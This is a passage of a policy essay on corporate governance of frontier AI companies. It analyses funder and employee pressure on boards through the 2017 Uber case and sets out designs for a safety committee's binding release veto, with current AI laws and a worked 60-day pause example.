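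Granovetter's model allows for the influence of friends. In one example, a man will join a riot once half the crowd has. Only 48 of 100 people have joined, but he knows 20 of the 100, and 15 of those have joined. If each friend counts twice as much as a stranger, he sees the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so he joins. Granovetter also expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, which fits the caution of Virginia's untenured staff in 2012.

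The number of signatures may matter less than who has signed. Hale (2017), in *Social Information and Political Participation on the Internet*, summarises a field experiment that gave people different figures for how many others had signed petitions or donated. The effect was strongest when the figure was above a million, far more people than any company's letter could attract. But the participants were reacting to strangers, and colleagues are probably more persuasive.

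These motives are hard to separate because they occur together. Long-serving employees often have both more shares and closer ties to the leader, and the shares lose their value if the organisation collapses. The best evidence would be a list of signatures with the time of each, matched to the signer's team, shares and length of service. A confidential survey would also help if researchers ran it before anyone knew who would win, because afterwards people who backed the winner have a reason to describe their support as loyalty.

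### What funders can do

A funder's strongest leverage is usually the money it has not yet paid. An investor that promises $100 million in four stages can attach conditions to each stage and stop paying after the second. Once it has paid everything, it can only complain, sue or use any votes it holds.

A supplier of computing capacity has similar power over an AI company, and the effect is faster because the company needs the machines every day and may not find enough of them elsewhere for months. The supplier's contract may forbid it to cut off a customer over a change of leader, and doing so would also cost it revenue. But it can promise spare machines to the people who are leaving, which makes a hiring offer more attractive.

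A funder's offer to hire the staff costs it nothing unless people accept, so a board should ask whether the funder would have reason to carry out the threat. A funder that needs the staff's work, or fears that a competitor will hire them, probably would.

Lawsuits are slower, and a funder that merely dislikes a lawful decision often has no claim to bring. If it does have a claim, the suit may influence the outcome long before a judge rules, for example by frightening off candidates for the top job. Donors seldom have votes and can rarely get past gifts back, so they mostly threaten to withhold new ones. The threat is weaker if the donor cares deeply about the cause, as Jon Huntsman did about the cancer institute that carries his name.

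Funders with votes can try to change an organisation from within (voice) instead of leaving it (exit). *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) compares the two strategies in companies whose activities affect outsiders. If most investors are socially responsible, voice achieves the best outcome for society and exit does not. If most are purely selfish, exit is more effective, though it generally still falls short of the best outcome. Exit can even make things worse than if everyone were selfish, because an individual's reasons for joining a boycott or selling shares may not match what is good for society. A funder who forces a board to retreat by threatening to leave may likewise be serving only its own interests.

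### Uber, 2017

Funders can also make a removal succeed. In June 2017 a group of investors in the ride-hailing company Uber got its co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, to resign, and he never returned to the job.

That February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, had described sexual harassment and discrimination at Uber. The company hired the law firm of Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, which conducted more than 200 interviews. The firm's first recommendation, published on 13 June, was to review Kalanick's responsibilities and reassign some of them. Uber was also fighting a trade secrets lawsuit from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. The board kept supporting Kalanick in public. Four days before Kalanick resigned, the director Arianna Huffington said that the leave of absence he had announced was solely his decision, according to Fortune's *Uber Co-Founder Travis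 Kalanick Resigns as CEO Under Investor Pressure* (2017).

On 20 June two venture capitalists delivered a letter to Kalanick at a Chicago hotel. They acted for five investors: Benchmark, First Round Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lowercase Capital and Fidelity. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) prints the text. The five stated that they held about 40 per cent of the votes and 28 per cent of the stock. They made four demands:

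- Kalanick must resign at once and for good.
- He must give two of the three board seats he controlled to independent directors.
- He must support a board-led search for his successor.
- The company must immediately hire a qualified finance chief, a post it had left without a proper holder for over two years.

He resigned that evening.

The investors did not have enough votes to remove Kalanick by themselves, and he held about 16 per cent. But a public fight would have been damaging. According to Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017), he also promised that evening to let the other directors approve his choices for the two seats. Relying on that promise, Benchmark held off on suing him for fraud and joining other large shareholders in a public attempt to remove him. Kalanick told employees he had accepted the investors' request so that Uber would not be "distracted with another fight".

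Within 12 hours, more than 1,100 employees had signed a letter asking the board to bring Kalanick back "in an operational role". Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return* put this at nearly 10 per cent of the staff, not counting drivers. If Uber had the 14,000 employees that the investors mentioned, it was about 8 per cent. Marinova (2017) reported that managers were circulating the petition, and quoted an email that called Kalanick "one of the best leaders I have seen" despite his flaws. Affection clearly played a part, and pressure may have too, since it is awkward to ignore a petition from one's manager.

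However, the employees did not threaten to leave in the letter, and no funder had offered to hire them as a group, so the board had little reason to fear a mass departure. Uber could probably also have survived one longer than an AI laboratory could, because drivers and passengers would have kept using the app.

The removal came closest to being reversed in the boardroom. Two days after resigning, Kalanick gave up the board seat reserved for the chief executive and appointed himself to one of the three seats he controlled. He then wrote that he was "not ready to sign" the agreement that would have put his promise about the other two seats into effect. On 10 August Benchmark sued to cancel all three seats, alleging that he had concealed serious misconduct when investors approved them in 2016.

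Benchmark explained the suit in a letter to employees, writing that the search had sometimes seemed "manipulated to deter candidates" so that Kalanick could return (Marinova, 2017, *Read Benchmark's Letter to Uber Employees Explaining Why It's Suing Former CEO*). Kalanick said he was "disappointed and baffled". Other shareholders took his side and asked Benchmark to give up its board seat and sell most of its stake. His lawyers argued in court papers that he had turned Benchmark's $12 million investment into more than $7 billion (Fortune, 2017).

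The dispute eased when Uber needed new money, in a funding round the Los Angeles Times (2017) described as vital. The Japanese investor SoftBank led a group that wanted to buy at least $1 billion of new shares, plus 14 to 17 per cent of the company from existing shareholders, according to Fortune's *Uber’s Board Approves Huge Investment While Reducing Founder Kalanick’s Influence* (2017). On 3 October the directors voted unanimously to give every share one vote, ending the extra votes held by Kalanick and other early shareholders. They also enlarged the board from 11 seats to 17.

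The reforms would take effect only if SoftBank's deal closed, so anyone who wanted the money had to accept them. SoftBank threatened to invest in Uber's rival Lyft if the deal failed (Fortune, 2017). Kalanick's share of the votes would fall from 16 to 11 per cent. In return, Benchmark agreed to drop its lawsuit once the deal and the reforms were in place. BuzzFeed News' *Uber Searches For Harmony After Board Limits The Power Of Its Former* reports that Kalanick also fended off two other proposals, which might have cost him two of his three seats and would have made it harder for him to become chief executive again, respectively.

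Investors persuaded Kalanick to resign before Uber's board had to test its power to dismiss him, so their success is little evidence of whether the directors could have removed him by themselves. There were good reasons for a change of leader. Uber had dismissed 20 employees for harassment and other misconduct, and Garrett Camp, a co-founder and longtime ally of Kalanick, admitted that the company had neglected its culture. But Benchmark had supported Kalanick while the problems grew, and the SoftBank deal would let it sell shares from a stake worth nearly $9 billion. Removing him happened to serve both Benchmark's interests and Uber's, but the next time investors want a leader gone, their interests may differ from the company's.

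### Bluffs and repeated disputes

The bargaining model assumes the board knows *p*, the probability that staff would leave, but staff who want their leader back have good reason to exaggerate it. Suppose the board starts with *p* at 0.3 and then receives a letter that nearly everyone has signed. Staff who would leave produce such a letter 95 times in 100. If bluffing staff produce one 60 times in 100, the letter raises *p* only to 0.40, and the board should still hold out. If bluffing staff produce one only 30 times in 100, *p* rises to 0.58, and the board should give way. Signed contracts with a new employer would be better evidence than a letter, because bluffing staff are less likely to sign them.

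The model also covers only a single dispute. If a board gives way once, the next leader may expect it to do so again. If the directors put the damage from that expectation at 15, taking the old leader back is worth 45 instead of 60, and they should hold out as long as *p* is below 0.61. The staff have a similar concern, since nobody will take their next threat seriously if they back down from this one. Both sides may therefore be more stubborn than a single dispute would justify, and end up with a walkout that neither wanted.

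Real departures are rarely all or nothing. An organisation might survive losing 300 people from sales and marketing but not the 20 who know how its main product works. The board's conduct also affects *p*, because staff who hear a convincing explanation on the first day may never sign anything.

Finally, board members may disagree about the odds, and they have their own reputations and safety to think about. If seven directors dismiss a leader by four votes to three, his supporters need to persuade only one of the four. In the starting example, that director would only have to decide that the chance of a walkout is 50 per cent rather than 40.

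## Designing a veto that binds an AI company

A board that dismisses its chief executive makes everyone in the organisation choose a side. If overseers only hold back one product, the leader stays, employees keep their jobs and pay, and they have less to gain by walking out. But overseers can lose a dispute over a product too, and the rules that would protect them have to be in place before the dispute starts.

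Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discuss many of the design choices in *How to design an AI ethics board*. Their subject is ethics boards, which promote ethical behaviour at a company, but most of the discussion applies to any body with a say over releases. They see an ethics board as one extra layer of protection and warn against expecting more.

### Approval before release

Overseers may have a right to object to a release or a right to approve it. The two differ most when overseers stay silent, because the company can then go ahead unless it needs their approval. A right to approve therefore protects better against people who don't tell overseers about a release, as when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

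Under Delaware law, directors run a company unless its charter provides otherwise. A charter could therefore forbid the release of any new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, without a safety committee's written approval. It could let a seven-member board override a refusal, but only with at least six votes. The directors would then need at least six votes to repeal that voting requirement too. Since 2024, Delaware has also let a company promise a shareholder, by contract, not to act without the approval of a named person or body.

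A board outside the company would rely on a contract with the company. Schuett and colleagues think this makes the board more independent, because managers can disband an internal one whenever they like, but the paper expects few companies to agree to it. It adds that a company that ignored the board's decision would at worst be liable for breach of contract. This may be too pessimistic, because American courts can order a party to keep its promise when money would not repair the harm, and a contract can record that both sides want that remedy. The main difficulty is that the company could release the model before a judge hears the case. Writing a huge fine into the contract would not solve this, because courts generally refuse to enforce sums that only punish.

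Managers could also call a release something else. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as "deploying" it. If a charter copied that definition, managers might describe a launch to 10,000 customers as an evaluation. The clause would also need to cover large trials, major updates and heavy internal use.

A company could build the rule into its computers too. Its servers would not run a new model for customers without two digital keys, one from management and one from the committee's staff. A cloud company that hosts the model could run this check. Engineers with enough access could still bypass the check, but they would have to do it deliberately and would probably leave a record.

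A deadline can turn a right to approve back into a right to object. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which a government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. An understaffed evaluator would therefore let models through by default. Company managers could get the same result by handing over test data late, so the committee's review period should start only when it has the data it asked for.

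### Pauses, triggers and practice

A 60-day pause gives managers and staff less to fight over than an open-ended refusal, and it gives overseers time to check their evidence. Market Basket's directors gained similar advantages in 2025 by suspending their chief executive before dismissing him. A charter might allow one renewal, and only if the committee has learned something new. Managers could wait for the pause to end without fixing anything, so the committee should make a decision about the model when it ends.

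Written triggers help reduce suspicion about overseers' motives. If a company has published a test and a limit, employees can see for themselves that a model exceeded the limit. If the pause starts automatically, overseers also don't need the courage to begin one.

But Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Managers might also adjust a model until it scores just below the limit. The committee therefore needs some discretion to pause a model without a trigger, perhaps by four votes out of five instead of three.

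Overseers could also use their power regularly on small matters, so that nobody sees the first large use as a coup. How much staff learn from this depends on how much executives give up by obeying the small vetoes. Suppose employees think their executives are equally likely to obey or defy a major veto. Executives who would obey it also obey every minor one, but those who would defy it still obey a minor one 95 times in 100. After executives obey six minor vetoes, the chance that they would obey a major one has risen only from 50 per cent to 58. If those who would defy a major veto would obey a minor one just 70 times in 100, because each requires them to give something up, six obeyed vetoes raise the chance to 89 per cent.

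A committee that only delays minor updates by a day has learned little about its power. It would learn more by frequently delaying important products, but that would annoy the people it depends on. One compromise is an annual rehearsal, in which the company actually holds back a scheduled release for a week while everyone follows the full procedure.

### Information, successors and secure seats

A committee with a strong veto still depends on the information it receives. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents, and recommend comparing several sources. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) argues that AI companies' public-interest teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent.

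A charter could give the committee its own lawyers, direct access to test results, and a few technical staff whom only the committee can dismiss. The committee would also need money that executives cannot cut off after an unwelcome decision. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over posts on Facebook and Instagram, has an annual budget of $20 million. According to Schuett and colleagues, Meta pays for it several years ahead through a trust.

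Independent staff can lose touch with the engineers, though, and find it harder to learn what is going on. The committee could reduce this problem by letting its staff attend the company's technical meetings. Other teams may also check risks less carefully because they assume the committee will catch their mistakes. To address this, the committee could require the company's own safety team to sign its assessment before the committee starts work.

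A pause requires an interim leader only if the chief executive defies it and the directors dismiss him. The company should choose a candidate in advance and make sure she is committed. She could confirm in writing each year that she would serve and would defend a properly made decision. A deputy probably knows the company's current work better than a retired executive does, but is more likely to be loyal to the chief executive. The board might keep the candidate's name confidential, because publishing it could make her look like a rival whom the chief executive would want to remove.

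Overseers also need protection from removal. Schuett and colleagues propose that removing an overseer should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and that nobody should lose a seat over the substance of a decision. Managers may still get rid of a critic by waiting for her term to end. One long, non-renewable term would protect her better than the one-year renewable terms of Anthropic's trustees. Directors can normally change who sits on their committees, so the charter must protect the committee seat as well as any board seat. It should also fix the committee's size, or the directors could add enough new members to outvote the existing ones.

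### Axon's ethics board, 2022

Overseers without formal power sometimes threaten to resign together. In 2022 the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, on 2 June, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station such drones in schools and other public places, linked to surveillance cameras. Nine board members resigned that month.

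Axon had promised to consult its AI ethics board but did not. The nine members who resigned wrote that they had "pleaded with the company to pull back" (Policing Project, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, 2022). They accepted that they were only advisers, and Axon had rejected their advice before. They published their statement on 6 June, and Axon halted its Taser drone project the same day, according to *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022).

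The resignations probably hastened the decision. Axon had announced the drones soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, and the departing members said it seemed to be exploiting the tragedies. A company that sells to police forces has good reason to avoid that accusation. The nine who resigned were also credible critics because they had worked with Axon for years. By their account, they had helped persuade it to keep facial recognition out of its products.

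But the board members could resign only once. Schuett and colleagues report that the resignations effectively ended the board. Axon later created a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. If Axon had revived the drones a year later, most of the people who knew the plan best would no longer have been there to object.

Resignation is even riskier for overseers who hold a veto. If a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, members who resign remove the obstacle to it. If the company needs the committee's approval, a mass resignation blocks the release until the seats are filled. That works only if the executives cannot fill them the next morning. The charter could let an outside trust or a court choose the new members, and forbid releases until those members have had 30 days to study the evidence.

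### Pay, share sales and computers

Employees have less reason to fight a veto if it does not threaten to cost them money the way Altman's dismissal did. A company could guarantee in its share plans that vesting continues during a pause or a change of leader. It could also forbid buyers in a tender offer to withdraw for either reason. Tender offer contracts often let a buyer withdraw after a serious setback to the business, so they would need an explicit exception for pauses and changes of leader.

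No contract can keep the share price up, however, and buyers who expect vetoes will offer less from the start. The company could promise to buy the shares itself, but it may be short of cash when a product is late. Employees of a listed company can sell on the stock exchange instead. They cannot lawfully trade on an important pause that the public doesn't know about, so the company would have to announce the pause quickly to let them sell.

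Investors could promise in an investment agreement not to retaliate against a veto. They might agree to pay later instalments on schedule and not to seek an overseer's removal for a year after a veto. An investor that broke the promise would owe damages, but a promise about existing instalments would not prevent an investor from retaliating later by declining to invest again.

A supplier of computers could likewise guarantee a fixed capacity for about 18 months, regardless of who leads the company or whether it releases a model. This would reassure staff that their work could continue. The supplier might still find it cheaper to break the contract, particularly if it was also an investor that wanted the old leader back. The company would also have to pay for the capacity during a pause. Buying from two suppliers would give each one less leverage over the company but make the systems more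 complicated.

### Promises not to hire

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff did much to defeat the board. Forbidding such offers is an obvious remedy, but the law makes this difficult, especially in California.

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain people from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow restraints. An AI company in California therefore cannot hold its staff to a promise not to join a competitor after a dispute.

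A promise between the company and its investor may be enforceable, because the same court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that a restraint between businesses can be valid if its effect on competition is reasonable. But a no-hire promise also limits employees who never agreed to it, and in *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007) a California appeals court refused to enforce a broad one in a consulting contract.

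Federal antitrust law is a further obstacle. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies give up agreements not to recruit one another's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims. An agreement between employers not to hire can be a crime if it stands alone. Courts are more lenient if the promise is a necessary part of a genuine joint project and no broader than the project needs.

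An investor that shares technology and computers with an AI company has a genuine joint project with it. The no-hire promise most likely to be lawful would cover only mass offers, last perhaps 90 days and leave individuals free to apply for jobs. Even so, its purpose would be to weaken the employees' bargaining position, which antitrust law protects. A board would be unwise to make its veto depend on such a clause.

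Restricting what the investor can do with its own assets would be safer. For example, a licence might not extend to a new subsidiary that employs most of the company's former staff. The staff could still leave, but they could not carry on the same work the next day. A court might object if the licence looked like a disguised ban on hiring. One reason not to trap employees is that safety researchers who think a company is reckless also need to be able to leave.

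### What the law requires now

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024) that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation. They had seen that pressure themselves, but one badly prepared dismissal cannot show that every internal safeguard would fail. Toner also wanted outside auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*.

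Three laws now matter most. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
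| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |
| Main enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| Power to stop a release for safety | None | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally.

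A company could use the act to strengthen its committee's veto. If its published framework forbids a release without the committee's approval, an executive who ignored the committee would put the company in breach of state law. But the penalty is small, and the company could rewrite its framework to remove that rule. It has up to 30 days after a major change to publish the new version and a justification, so the public might not learn of the change until after the release.

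SB 53 also protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. That list doesn't clearly include an outside trustee or committee member, so a company that wants staff to speak to its overseers should extend the protection by contract. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must share its reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses, but a model could be released long before the next quarterly update.

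California State Assembly staff recorded that legislators removed the bill's protection for contractors and cut the top penalty from $10 million. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel for reports but thought the protections fell short. The act lets a court temporarily stop a company from retaliating against a covered employee, but it doesn't give the court power to stop the release the employee complained about.

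New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's duties closely resemble California's. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the developer's owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators had earlier dropped a requirement for outside auditors.

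The EU's power is much stronger. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may talk to the provider first, and it can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Commission prefers to start with informal discussions and use its formal powers if those fail.

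The Commission's unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It still moved quickly, and the first formal requests went out on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But providers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, and its orders cover only the European market. None of the three laws gives a veto to a company's own overseers.

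The United States has no federal equivalent. According to Khan, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests, whereas OpenAI's plan called only for evaluation. Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes a draft bill from the same month that would have let state attorneys general seek injunctions and given licensed auditors access to company materials. The later FRONTIER Act, still pending, would put a new Commerce Department official in charge of licensing auditors (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026).

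Congress could also weaken state laws. As written, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. But in November 2026 one of its sponsors called for a version that would leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Khan's concern about OpenAI's plan also applies here. If Congress overrides the states before federal tests and auditors exist, neither set of rules will work for a while.

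### A 60-day pause

Suppose a Delaware company with seven directors plans to release a model on 15 March 2027 and expects sales of $5 million a day. Its charter requires approval from a five-member safety committee. A pause starts automatically if the model succeeds in more than 40 of 200 attempts to break into simulated computer networks.

| Date | Event | Rule that matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | An outside tester reports 54 successful break-ins, and a 60-day pause begins | The tester sends the results to managers and the committee at the same time |
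| 3 March | The committee confirms the pause by 4 votes to 1, and the company announces it | The committee can meet at two days' notice |
| 8 March | The chief executive appeals | The pause continues during the appeal |
| 22 March | An appeal panel upholds the pause by 2 votes to 1 | The panel must decide within two weeks |
| 16 April | With new safeguards, the model succeeds 22 times in 200 | The outside tester, not the company, chooses the networks |
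| 23 April | The committee approves the release | It publishes its reasons and any conditions |

The first result, 27 per cent, is well above the limit. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 21 and 33 per cent. If the tester had found 42 successes, or 21 per cent, the true rate might easily have been below the limit, and it would have made sense to run a larger test first.

Small procedural rules matter, including how much notice a meeting requires. Schuett and colleagues report that Meta's Oversight Board can hold a remote meeting at two days' notice but needs eight weeks for one in person. A committee that could meet only in person, on the same notice, would spend almost the whole pause waiting.

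The appeal panel has three members. The company picks one, the committee picks another, and the third comes from a list that both sides approved a year earlier. The panel decides only whether the model exceeded the limit and whether the committee followed its procedure. The chief executive argues that the simulated networks lacked ordinary defences, so the test exaggerated the danger. One panel member agrees. The other two think the complaint is reasonable but not strong enough to end the pause, and they ask the tester to use better-defended networks next time.

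The second test gives 11 per cent, with a probable range of 7 to 15. The committee could now approve the model for all customers, or only for those whose identity the company has checked. If the result had still been above 20 per cent, the committee could have renewed the pause once and then refused approval. Schuett and colleagues suggest that directors might override such a board if they reach the same majority. If the committee refused approval by four votes to one (80 per cent), six of the seven directors would have to vote to override it, because five would be only 71 per cent.

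The chief executive might also ignore the committee and order a release on 15 March. The locked servers would be the first obstacle. If engineers bypassed the lock, the committee could ask a court for an urgent order, and the directors could withdraw the model or dismiss the chief executive. California's attorney general could sue if the company had put the approval rule in its published framework, but the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, less than five hours of the model's expected sales. If the directors were unwilling to act, the company might treat that penalty as a minor expense.

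### Objections to strong overseers

Overseers will sometimes hold back a safe model. In the example, this delays the release by 39 days and costs the company up to $195 million in sales, though some customers will buy later. If the feared accident would cost $10 billion, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 2 percentage points. If the accident would cost $1 billion, about the smallest property loss that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, the delay would have to lower the chance by nearly 20 points. This is a reason to limit the veto to severe dangers, and to keep pauses short, because a time limit caps the cost of a mistake.

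Strong overseers may also entrench themselves. After Altman's dismissal, IAI's *We need to democratize AI* called it alarming that four people could decide a company's fate while giving only a vague explanation. Protected seats make that problem worse, since a lazy, captured or mistaken committee is hard to remove. Fixed terms, published reasons and an appeal panel would help. So would a yearly outside review of the committee's approvals as well as its refusals, because a committee that approves everything can do more harm than one that delays too much.

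Schuett and colleagues suggest that a central body might oversee several companies' ethics boards. It could compare their decisions and notice if one board was far more lenient than the others, but somebody would have to watch it too. A public authority has a better claim to that role because voters can ultimately replace the people who run it. But regulators have weaknesses too. Lawfare lists their lack of expertise, the risk of industry capture, and companies' ability to do research in other countries.

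The hardest objection to answer is that a careful company will lose its lead to a careless one. A company that is six months ahead can pause for 60 days and stay ahead, but one that is two weeks ahead would fall behind. If a rival then released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, the pause might have achieved very little.

A charter could let the committee end a pause early once a rival has released a similar model. But if every company had this clause, the least careful one would in effect decide how long the others paused. A legal rule that applied to every company would avoid this in the markets it covered, because competitors could not gain there by ignoring it. Without such a rule, a pause makes most sense when the company can fix the danger within weeks, or when no rival is close to releasing the same capability.
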